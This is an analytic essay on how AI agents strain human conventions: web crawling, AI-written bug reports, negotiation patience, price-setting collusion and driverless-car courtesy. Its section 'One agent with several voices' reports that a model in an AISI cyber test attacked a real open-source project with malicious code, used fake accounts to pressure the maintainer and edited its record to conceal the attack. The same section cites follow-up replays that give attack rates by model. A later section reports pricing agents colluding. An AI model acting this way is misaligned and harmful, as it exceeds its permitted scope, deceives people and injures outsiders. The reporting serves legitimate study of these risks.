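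Crawlers cost some hosts more than the number of visits suggests. Large sites keep copies of popular pages in caches, on computers near their readers. If a thousand people in one region read the same article, the main data centre may have to send it only once, but when a crawler reads a thousand obscure articles, the data centre has to send them all. Chen and colleagues cite a report from Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, that AI crawlers tend to request rarely read pages, which the regional caches don't hold, so the requests go through to the main data centres. Caching saved Wikimedia money because people have limited time and mostly read the same things.

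Some agents also make wasteful requests. xAI's program made a median of six requests per question and read only the first half megabyte of a long page, though the site had to send the whole page each time. A busy server can ask visitors to wait before trying again. In the test, none of the three companies' programs waited the requested ten seconds and then retried, though Anthropic's usually gave up, which puts no burden on the site. The shared copies reduce the load on sites, because a page fetched for one user's question can answer the next user's question without another visit. This practice saves hosts some bandwidth but also loses them readers.

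Kim and colleagues cite several accounts, mostly blog posts, of sites that went offline under thousands of requests from AI companies' crawlers. These accounts show that crawlers can severely harm a small host, but not how often this happens.

### Whether closing a site is erosion

Many owners have responded by restricting access, at first over training data. According to *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than 5% of the text in the training collections studied, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of top sites ban AI crawlers by name, a further 27.2% ban all bots, and only 1.8% explicitly welcome AI crawlers. Zyte sells scraping tools, but its figures are similar to the academic count in *ScrapeBench*, where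 602 sites (32% of the sample) have a ban in robots.txt.

Other sites have stopped relying on requests and now block bots. TollBit reported in 2025 that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots had risen by 336% in a year. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that one large network now blocks agents by default on new domains' pages that carry advertisements. In *here come the bots*, Judd (2026) writes that United Airlines is moving to block bots from booking and check-in, and that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse from shopping on its site. She also describes a Cloudflare tool that leads unauthorised crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages to waste their time.

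A convention erodes when people stop keeping it or leave. A site owner who adds a crawler's name to robots.txt has done neither, because the owner is using the convention for its original purpose and still trusts the crawler's operator to comply. The 12.7% in Zyte's survey are therefore poor evidence of erosion, and many of the sites that ban all bots may have done so for reasons unrelated to AI. The growth in technical blocking is better evidence, because an owner who installs a block no longer trusts operators to comply. Motives for blocking still vary. Amazon, for example, has a commercial reason to keep out a rival's shopping agent, however well the agent behaves.

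Crawler operators now benefit less from restraint, which is the clearest sign that the convention is eroding. A site that bans or blocks bots by name stops those that give their real name, but a program that poses as a browser may get through. Operators who follow the rules lose access to more pages each year, while less scrupulous competitors keep theirs. A ban on all bots also shuts out crawlers that have nothing to do with AI. As in the model with 100 participants, operators who comply may eventually do better by leaving the convention.

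Not every owner can leave, however. *terms.txt* reports Cloudflare's view that a small site has to choose between allowing AI training and becoming hard to find. GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often explicitly ban, and also the one they most often explicitly allow. Some owners evidently still expect to gain from allowing AI crawlers, or fear that blocking them would be worse. The web's convention has weakened, but most sites in Zyte's survey had no rule against AI crawlers.

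### Bug reports that take longer to check than to write

Volunteer software projects depend on a different kind of restraint. Anyone may read and use open-source code and propose changes to it, and the project's maintainers, who are often unpaid, decide which changes to accept. Maintainers traditionally look at every report of a security flaw, because any report they ignore might be real and put all their users at risk. This was manageable while a convincing report took skill and hours of work. Someone who put in that effort had usually found a flaw, or at least believed they had.

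A language model can write a convincing report of a software flaw in a minute, but checking it still takes a person who knows the code. Suppose each check takes three hours. If one report in five is real, maintainers spend 15 hours for each flaw they find. If the share falls to one in fifty, they spend 150 hours, and a small team may have no time left to fix anything.

This happened to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. The project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine flaws. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, recounts how Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried several ways to keep out careless AI-written reports. He required people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public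 helped somewhat, but not enough. The bounty ended in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, people could still report flaws through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but would no longer be paid.

As with benefit claims, effort used to deter people who had little chance of success. Once a report takes almost no effort to write, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of a reward is attractive, and the sender loses nothing by labelling the flaw "critical". Removing the reward ends the incentive to send long-shot reports, but it also takes payment away from honest researchers, who still have to do the work.

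Sending an unchecked report in the hope of a bounty fits the definition of exploiting a convention well. The sender gains only because maintainers still read every report, which they can do only while most people check their findings first. The end of curl's bounty scheme also counts as partial erosion, since the maintainers stopped paying for reports but still read them. Stenberg blames people more than AI, and in most respects he is right. As with the surge in letters to public services, people chose to send these reports and used a model to write them.

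AI also finds real flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that collects coverage of the decision, notes that, to Stenberg's knowledge, over a hundred useful reports prepared with AI's help have led to fixes. A project that banned AI would have lost these. But better reports don't remove the shortage of maintainers' time. A genuine report usually takes longer to deal with than a false one, because somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and make sure that it doesn't break anything else. If both the number of reports and the share that are good rise, the maintainers' problem changes from wasted work to more useful work than they can do.

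### One agent with several voices

Maintainers also rely on each person speaking through only one account. If three people say a proposed change looks good, a maintainer may reasonably count that as three opinions. Anyone could always open extra accounts, but this was fairly rare because keeping several invented people active and consistent is tedious.

In July 2026, a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that an agent can do this without anyone telling it to. The institute had given several models a security exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. During one run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, October 2026). The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the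 code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and no evidence of real-world harm. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The case shows that such behaviour is possible, but provides little evidence of how often it would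 happen in ordinary use.

The agent may have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. A mistaken belief is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues think it reasoned its way towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task.

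The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually described the results it was seeing as fabricated. The newer Claude models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. But they also recognised tests of their conduct much more often, so the researchers could not tell whether these models had become more trustworthy or only better at spotting a test.

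Submitting malicious code is an attack, and would be wrong even in a project with no conventions. But the fake accounts also exploited the assumption, false here, that several accounts belong to several people. The project was safe because people examined the code itself. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer rejected it despite the apparent support. Such checks take skilled people's time, and at curl, unchecked AI-written reports had already used up that time.

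## Patience in negotiation and price-setting

In a negotiation, a person who loses patience helps the other side. A seller who knows that a buyer wants to finish by lunchtime can hold out for a higher price, so an AI agent that never tires of haggling seems to give its user an advantage over anyone who does tire of it.

### Why patience is bargaining power

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, calculated how much patience can be worth. Two players divide a pie of size 1, which could be the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. One proposes a split. The other accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round, and they take turns until one of them accepts.

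Waiting costs both players something. Each has a discount factor, which is the value now of receiving 1 a round later. Someone with a discount factor of 0.90 would be equally happy with 90 pence now or £1 in the next round. If d1 is the first mover's discount factor and d2 is the second mover's, and both players know these numbers and reason perfectly, the first mover's share is

(1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

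To see why, let x be the share that the first mover keeps when proposing, and y the share that the second mover would keep when proposing a round later. If the second mover rejects the first offer, they get y after a wait, which is worth d2·y now. The first mover offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x. Combining the two equations gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2). The numerator is the fraction that the second mover loses by waiting one round, so a hurried opponent raises the first mover's share. The first mover's own impatience reduces that share, because a smaller d1 makes the denominator larger.

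| First mover | Second mover | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (0.90) | Person (0.90) | 53% | 47% |
| Agent (0.99) | Person (0.90) | 92% | 8% |
| Person (0.90) | Agent (0.99) | 9% | 91% |
| Agent (0.99) | Agent (0.99) | 50% | 50% |

Going first gives a small advantage when both sides are equally patient and hardly matters when one side is much more patient. In all four cases the players agree in the first round, without the more patient side having to wait, because both sides know that it could.

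Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount each round, such as the value of an hour spent haggling. The split is then even more lopsided. A first mover with the lower cost gets the whole sum, and one with the higher cost gets only as much as a round costs the other side. Suppose a person and an agent are dividing £1,000, and each round costs the person £5 and the agent a penny. If the agent opens, it takes the full £1,000. The person could refuse and make the next offer, but would spend £5 to gain a penny. If the person opens, they keep a penny. The outcome would be the same if a round cost the person only 2 pence, because all that matters is whose cost is lower.

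### What an agent can and cannot change

An agent spares its user the time and effort of haggling, but not the losses from delay. A buyer who needs a car for work tomorrow loses just as much by waiting when an agent does the negotiating. If the two sides alternate daily offers, and the daily discount factor is 0.90 for the buyer and 0.99 for the dealer, a buyer who makes the first offer gets about 9% of the gains from the deal. Exchanging offers every second instead of every day doesn't help the buyer. Both sides lose far less per round, but the buyer still loses about ten times as much as the dealer, so the split stays close to 9 to 91.

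A buyer in a hurry can tell an agent to bargain as if there were no hurry. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the user's real cost of delay, which it calls economic patience, from the patience the user instructs the agent to bargain with, which it calls strategic patience. The bluff works only if the other side believes it. Otherwise, the buyer ends up waiting and bears the real cost of the delay.

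People who face a patient agent can also turn to another dealer or send an agent of their own. A buyer who could get 40% of the pie from another dealer won't accept 8%, so the agent can take at most 60%. If the buyer sends an equally tireless agent, and both users lose equally little from delay, the split returns to about half each.

Patience does seem to help human negotiators. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises research from 2020 on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. The paper also reports that experienced buyers and sellers did better, so some of the apparent effect of patience may be due to skill.

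Tireless haggling can come close to exploiting a convention. Suppose a shop gives a discount to anyone who argues for half an hour, which it can afford because few people do. A customer with an agent gets the discount, but only while most customers pay full price. If they all had agents, the shop would raise its prices or stop haggling. However, the other customers pay full price because they dislike arguing, not for anyone else's benefit, so the discount is more like a tax refund that most people don't bother to claim than a place in a queue.

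### How language models bargain

Experiments so far do not show that language models are reliably patient bargainers. Some models give too much away to get a deal, and others keep haggling when it costs their side money.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and models play the same trading game in groups of three. Games used two, three or four colours of chips, and each player started with ten of each colour. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values, between 10 cents and $1, for the other colours. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another valued them at 90, both could gain from a trade. Each player made three proposals. The 216 human players received their gains from one game as a bonus. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o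 agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of statistical programs that estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted or refused.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The statistical programs did better in every version, with 74% to 80%, and Gemini did worse. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, even though they were trading with anonymous strangers. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other models readily accepted such offers. The statistical programs asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

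A negotiator who gives five chips for one is very unlike Rubinstein's patient player. But the game measured generosity better than patience, because it ended after nine proposals and players lost nothing by waiting. The models also date from 2024, and none of them played against a person.

Liang and Xu tested patience directly in 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment within ten rounds, and both knew how much each side would lose with every round. In theory they should have settled in 1.25 rounds on average, but they took 2.98, and the strongest models took longest. The delay wiped out between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, depending on how costly waiting was. A patient player in Rubinstein's sense loses little by waiting, but these agents kept haggling despite large losses that a user would have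 to bear.

Patience affected how the agents divided the gains, but less than the theory predicts. In matches between different companies' best models, patient buyers (with a discount factor of 0.90) got 81% of the gains when bargaining with impatient sellers (0.40), compared with a predicted 91%. When the discount factors were reversed, the buyers got 46% rather than the predicted 13%. The agents seem to have leaned towards an equal split.

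Agents sometimes earned more by misrepresenting their patience. When a seller's real discount factor was 0.70, seven of the nine models earned more if the instructions set it at 0.90, which made the seller appear more patient. However, the researchers gave the other agent the same false number as a fact, and a real opponent would have reason to doubt it. For buyers, the best setting varied by model, and some did better by appearing more hurried than they were.

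*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same small OpenAI model. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over furniture, leases and jobs. Agents with friendly, sympathetic instructions reached more deals, while those with dominant instructions got more out of the deals they reached.

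In a smaller market with real goods, tough instructions made no clear difference. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Each employee had $100 to spend and could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees who had asked their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay significantly less, nor did they sell for significantly more after accounting for their higher asking prices.

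The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic secretly ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had Opus, its most advanced model at the time, and others had the smaller Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Haiku rated their deals just as fair. In one negotiation between two Opus agents, the seller asked for $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer offered $55, and they settled on $65 after the seller suggested the human convention of splitting the difference. When Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got $38.

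Agents can also be impatient. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents shop for consumers, every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. People can exploit such habits. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes an experiment in which people haggled with language models over the price of a car. They reached a deal about 60% of the time and found tricks that exploited the models' behaviour.

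### Whether people become less fair

Qian and colleagues predict that agents could weaken human norms of fairness in two ways. People who learn that models concede easily may demand more from them, and people who often deal with ruthless agents may stop making fair offers. Qian and colleagues could not test either prediction because the people in their study negotiated only with one another.

There is evidence that people are less generous when they know an AI is involved. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. People offered an average of 4.81 points out of 10 when another person would decide, but 4.53 when ChatGPT would decide for that person. The difference is small, but it reduced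 what a real person could earn. When people didn't know whether they were dealing with ChatGPT, they treated the other side much as they treated people.

In another experiment, everyone was human but the screen labelled some players as AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human in the same groups. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Most of the gap in earnings came from worse terms, and the rest from being left out more often. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made little difference.

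This penalty could offset some of the benefit of a tireless agent. It also gives users a reason to hide their agents. Dvorak and colleagues found that people handed decisions to ChatGPT slightly more often when the other side couldn't tell (41% of the time, compared with 38%).

People make less generous offers to AI than to other people, but they still hold machines to a standard of fairness, and a somewhat stricter one. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various offers and rejections were. Participants judged offers from a machine acting for someone more harshly than the same offers from a person, and thought it more appropriate to reject the machine's offers.

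These experiments also measure how people treat AI from the start, whereas erosion would mean that people became less fair over time, or less fair to one another. Godazgar and colleagues found little change in the gap over ten rounds, but those took at most 20 minutes, too short to reveal a slow decline. The gap may not be permanent either. A review of 138 papers, cited in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), found that people cooperate less with machines, but in experiments from 2018, people and machines cooperated about as well as pairs of people once the machines could send scripted messages. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* concludes that AI neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation. The decline of fairness among people is therefore still a prediction.

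### How sellers can keep prices high without talking

Patience can also help competing sellers, at their customers' expense. Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices themselves. Two petrol stations break the law if they secretly agree to charge 10 pence more, but usually not if each charges more because it expects the other to do the same.

The distinction worked reasonably well because people usually had to talk to collude. They had to settle on a price, check that nobody was cheating and punish anyone who did. Doing this by watching each other's posted prices was slow and unreliable, while meetings and messages left evidence. The law relied on a human limit, much as privacy law relied on the trouble of visiting courthouses. Silent collusion differs from queue-jumping because the customers aren't keeping a convention that the sellers can exploit.

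Fast, tireless monitoring makes it easier for competitors to keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two petrol stations each earn £500 a day at a high price and £200 a day at a competitive one. A station that undercuts the other earns £1,000 a day until the other responds, after which both earn £200. If the other manager takes a week to notice, undercutting brings in an extra £3,500, and it takes nearly 12 days of lower profits to cancel that out. A manager who needs cash this month might be tempted. If software responds within ten minutes, the extra profit is about £3.50, and the lower profits cancel it out within 17 minutes. Undercutting then becomes pointless, so the high price can last.

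It gets harder with more sellers. Suppose n sellers share the profit equally at the high price, and a seller who undercuts takes the whole profit for one round, after which nobody earns anything. If d is each seller's discount factor, keeping to the high price is worth 1/(n(1 − d)) of one round's total profit. Undercutting is worth 1. The high price can last only if

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain high prices, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. When software shortens a round from a week to a few minutes, money in the next round is worth almost as much as money now, so even eight sellers can easily meet this condition. Meeting it makes high prices possible, but the sellers still have to reach them, and low prices remain possible too. One impatient seller can also stop high prices from lasting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026)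 presents a model in which differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the least patient seller has the most to gain from undercutting.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes 2020 work by Calvano and colleagues on simple learning programs, which try out prices and keep those that earn more. In simulated markets, these programs learned to set prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues later found that language models also set high prices in the same kind of market, although nobody had told the models to collude.

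Anthropic reported a similar result in August 2026. It put three to eight agents into a pricing game where each had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Under existing law, such messages could probably count as evidence of an agreement, if an investigator thought to look for them. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

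Anthropic describes the silent version as collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Sellers with identical costs also charge the same price when they compete fiercely, and Anthropic does not say how high prices were in these games. It notes that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. Real competitors are likely to use different models and instructions, which could make it harder for them to settle on a price without talking.

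### Petrol stations and online shops

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges and pays for fuel. Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to a 2020 version of the study.

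Margins didn't rise at stations without competitors, which suggests that the software raised margins elsewhere by weakening competition. Better demand prediction should have raised margins at both kinds of station.

The weakest part of the study is how it identifies adopters. The researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, but some stations may have changed their pricing for other reasons. Stations also choose whether to adopt, and might do so when local conditions are already changing. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

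Economists also disagree about why prices rise. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites Musolff's finding that repricing on Amazon follows patterns consistent with tacit collusion. It also cites work by Brown and MacKay, in which prices rise for all sellers, even without collusion, when some can change their prices faster than others. A shop that changes its prices once a week has little to gain from cutting them, because a rival that reprices hourly will quickly match any cut. Brown and MacKay's result fits poorly with the German finding that nothing changed when only one of two petrol stations adopted the software, though online shops and petrol stations may work differently.

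The software's design also matters. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reviews research suggesting that prices can stay competitive if a program learns from the profits it would have made at other prices as well as from those it made. Most of the research covers markets with only two sellers, and both theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers. The evidence of collusion is therefore strongest for places like a road with two petrol stations and much weaker for a large online market.

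Another possible explanation is that competitors buy their software from the same company. Clark and Ershov (2023), who also co-wrote the petrol study, discuss this in an article for competition lawyers, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. A shared supplier could coordinate its customers' prices even if they never contact one another. Investigators could then examine each station's contract with the supplier, which would be more familiar evidence than two programs watching each other's prices.

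## Courtesy and caution on the road

A negotiator that never tires can get a better price because the other side expects it to hold out. Autonomous vehicles never tire either, but other road users expect them to give way, so their patience tends to delay their passengers. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes Riley Rojas, a Texan who exploits Waymo's driverless taxis by going ahead of them at stop signs, even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop.

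### Why people give way

Traffic law settles many but not all questions of who goes first. At a four-way stop in the United States, the first car to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the right does. Drivers still have to agree on who arrived first, and sometimes two turning cars have no clear order. A driver joining a line of traffic from a side road depends on somebody leaving a gap. People handle such cases with eye contact, hand signals and indicator lights, and often take turns by tacit agreement, according to *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023).

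At crossings, custom can contradict the law. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) states that on most streets, pedestrians who have the right of way still wait for cars. Customs also vary by place. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly among the scooters while tourists hesitate and then dash.

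Game theorists call this kind of encounter chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs below come from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), with the row player's points listed first.

| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **Go** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a driver thinks the other driver will go with probability p. Going is worth 100(1 − p) on average, and yielding is worth 70(1 − p) + 20p. Going is better when 30(1 − p) > 20p, which means p is below 60%.

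A score of zero is a mild penalty for a crash. If a crash loses a driver 10,000 points, going is better only when the chance that the other driver also goes is below about 0.3%. Other drivers can then be polite almost all the time without anyone taking advantage of them, because everyone else does better to wait as long as one driver in 300 is distracted, drunk or stubborn enough to keep going.

If a car always yields and everyone knows it, p falls to zero. Anyone who meets it then earns 100 by going and 70 by yielding, so their best reply is to go. The car's best reply is to yield and take 20, since going would cause a crash. Neither side can do better by changing alone, so the same thing will happen at the next junction.

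Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied this reasoning to crossings. In his model, a pedestrian gives way to a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving car (UC Santa Cruz, *Driving Change*). He expects pedestrians in dense city centres to cross wherever they like and cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane. He compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of five-year-olds with no adults around (quoted in UC Santa Cruz, *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). Self-driving cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake.

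His prediction applies only when the car has enough room to stop, so nobody can safely step out just in front of one. People must also be able to tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that Millard-Ball expected a long period of mixed traffic in which people often couldn't tell and would wait to be sure. A field experiment on following distances is consistent with the second condition, since drivers reacted differently to an autonomous car only when they could see that it was one.

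The human limit that protects courtesy here is one of reliability, rather than speed, patience, persistence or number. People can't always be trusted to pay attention or keep their temper, so others are careful around them. A perfectly reliable car removes that reason for care. At a crossing, this may give pedestrians the right of way they already had in law, much as an agent may help someone claim a benefit. Rojas, however, takes a turn that belongs to someone else. She gains only while other cars keep to the order of arrival, and if everyone drove as she does, the junction would jam.

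### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Waymo's cars record the vehicles around them as they drive, so researchers can compare how people treat a Waymo with how they treat one another in the same traffic. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 of these recordings, each about nine seconds long, for drivers who changed lanes and ended up close in front of another vehicle. They found 706 such cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles.

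| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, vehicle behind at 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical gap in front of the Waymo was two metres shorter, and most of this difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cut-ins at similar speeds. This fits the prediction from the game of chicken. But the most dangerous cut-ins, with gaps of less than five metres, were less common in front of the Waymo. They should have been more common if drivers were simply exploiting a car that always brakes. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking prevents such small gaps from lasting.

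They also offer a more innocent explanation for the shorter gaps. Drivers may have noticed that a Waymo brakes smoothly and consistently, and correctly concluded that a gap of seven and a half metres is safer in front of it than in front of a person who might be looking at a phone. Even so, the Waymo has to make room. In the two seconds after a cut-in, it typically slowed by 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for a human driver.

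Alhuraish and colleagues take the higher speeds in front of the Waymo as a sign that drivers expect it to accommodate them, but the speeds may instead support the innocent explanation. The cars cutting in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with about 4 km/h faster than the human drivers. A short gap is less dangerous when the car in front is pulling away, and in more than nine out of ten cut-ins in front of the Waymo, the two vehicles weren't getting closer. The comparison at similar speeds doesn't settle this, because it matched the speed of the vehicle behind and not the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

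The study has other limits. The recordings come from a few American cities, and nobody asked the drivers what they were thinking. Some of the human-driven vehicles were up to 75 metres from the Waymo and may have been in denser traffic. A Waymo also leaves more space ahead of it than most people do, which could change where drivers enter. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that autonomous cars allow at least two metres of extra room, though more drivers might enter a larger gap.

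Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, found less conflict in the same recordings. They sorted vehicles in 7,636 lane changes into a cooperative and a less cooperative group, based on features such as how sharply and quickly they moved. A larger share of the Waymos than of the human-driven vehicles was in the cooperative group, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in ahead. But by their estimates, the driver changing lanes faced a social dilemma, a choice in which self-interest works against cooperation, in only about 4% of lane changes, and the driver behind faced one in about 11%. Hardly any of these dilemmas had the structure of chicken. The researchers stress that they aimed to develop a method, because the recordings contain inaccuracies. That caution also applies to the cut-in study, whose main result is a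 difference of two metres.

Junctions may be a better place to look for chicken than lane changes. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, used data from 50 New York drivers who wore virtual-reality headsets and steered through a four-way junction. An autonomous car matched their speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, another never did, and a third imitated human drivers. The researchers' counts of who crossed first give these shares for the person:

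| Autonomous car | Car's right of way | Person's right of way | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Imitates people | 45% | 69% | 60% |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% | 6% |

Right of way clearly affected who went first only when the car behaved like a human driver. When the car always yielded, people went first almost as often when it wasn't their turn as when it was, and when it never yielded, they hardly ever went first. The rule mattered when people couldn't be sure what the car would do. These figures don't show that anyone meant to exploit the yielding car. It slowed down regardless of what the person did, so some drivers probably thought it was letting them go first.

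### Why people treat machines worse

Karpus and colleagues tested motives more directly by having people play short games for money with either an anonymous person or an AI. In the chicken game with the payoffs above, where each point was worth two cents, 69% of people yielded to another person and 56% yielded to the AI. About 70% predicted that the AI would yield, compared with 67% for a human partner, so they didn't expect the AI to behave any worse.

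The gap was much larger when people already knew that their partner had been cooperative. In a trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player then chose between 70 points each and taking 100, which left the first player with nothing. When trusted, 75% of second players shared if their partner was a person, but only 34% did if it was an AI. In another game, where the partner had taken a risk that could bring it no extra gain, 43% returned a person's kindness and 22% an AI's. Those who didn't return it felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI.

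In a game where betraying a cooperative partner left the player ahead of the partner but with less money than cooperating would have, people cooperated with AI about as often as with humans, so they didn't seem to be giving up money just to beat the machine. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people trust AI to cooperate but exploit it when doing so benefits them. People also make less generous offers to AI in bargaining experiments, which fits this explanation.

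The evidence is weakest for chicken, the game that most resembles driving. When the researchers repeated the trust and chicken games with different descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the trust game, but the difference in chicken shrank. They attribute this partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* also concludes that the pattern does not hold across cultures.

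An AI in a laboratory game has no use for money, but a robotaxi may be carrying a passenger who is late for work. Some participants in the repeated games heard that the AI was earning money for an institution, and they still exploited it in the trust game. But harming an institution is less personal than delaying someone visible in the back seat. Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, worries about the combined effect of many small selfish acts. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, she warns that if nobody lets autonomous cars join the traffic, they will form jams at the side of the road.

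### Waymo's more assertive cars

If a company's cars lose every contest with other drivers, the obvious remedy is to make them less polite. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that Waymo did this in San Francisco. Its cars used to wait if another car reached a stop sign at the same moment, and they reliably let in drivers trying to get round an obstacle. Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive".

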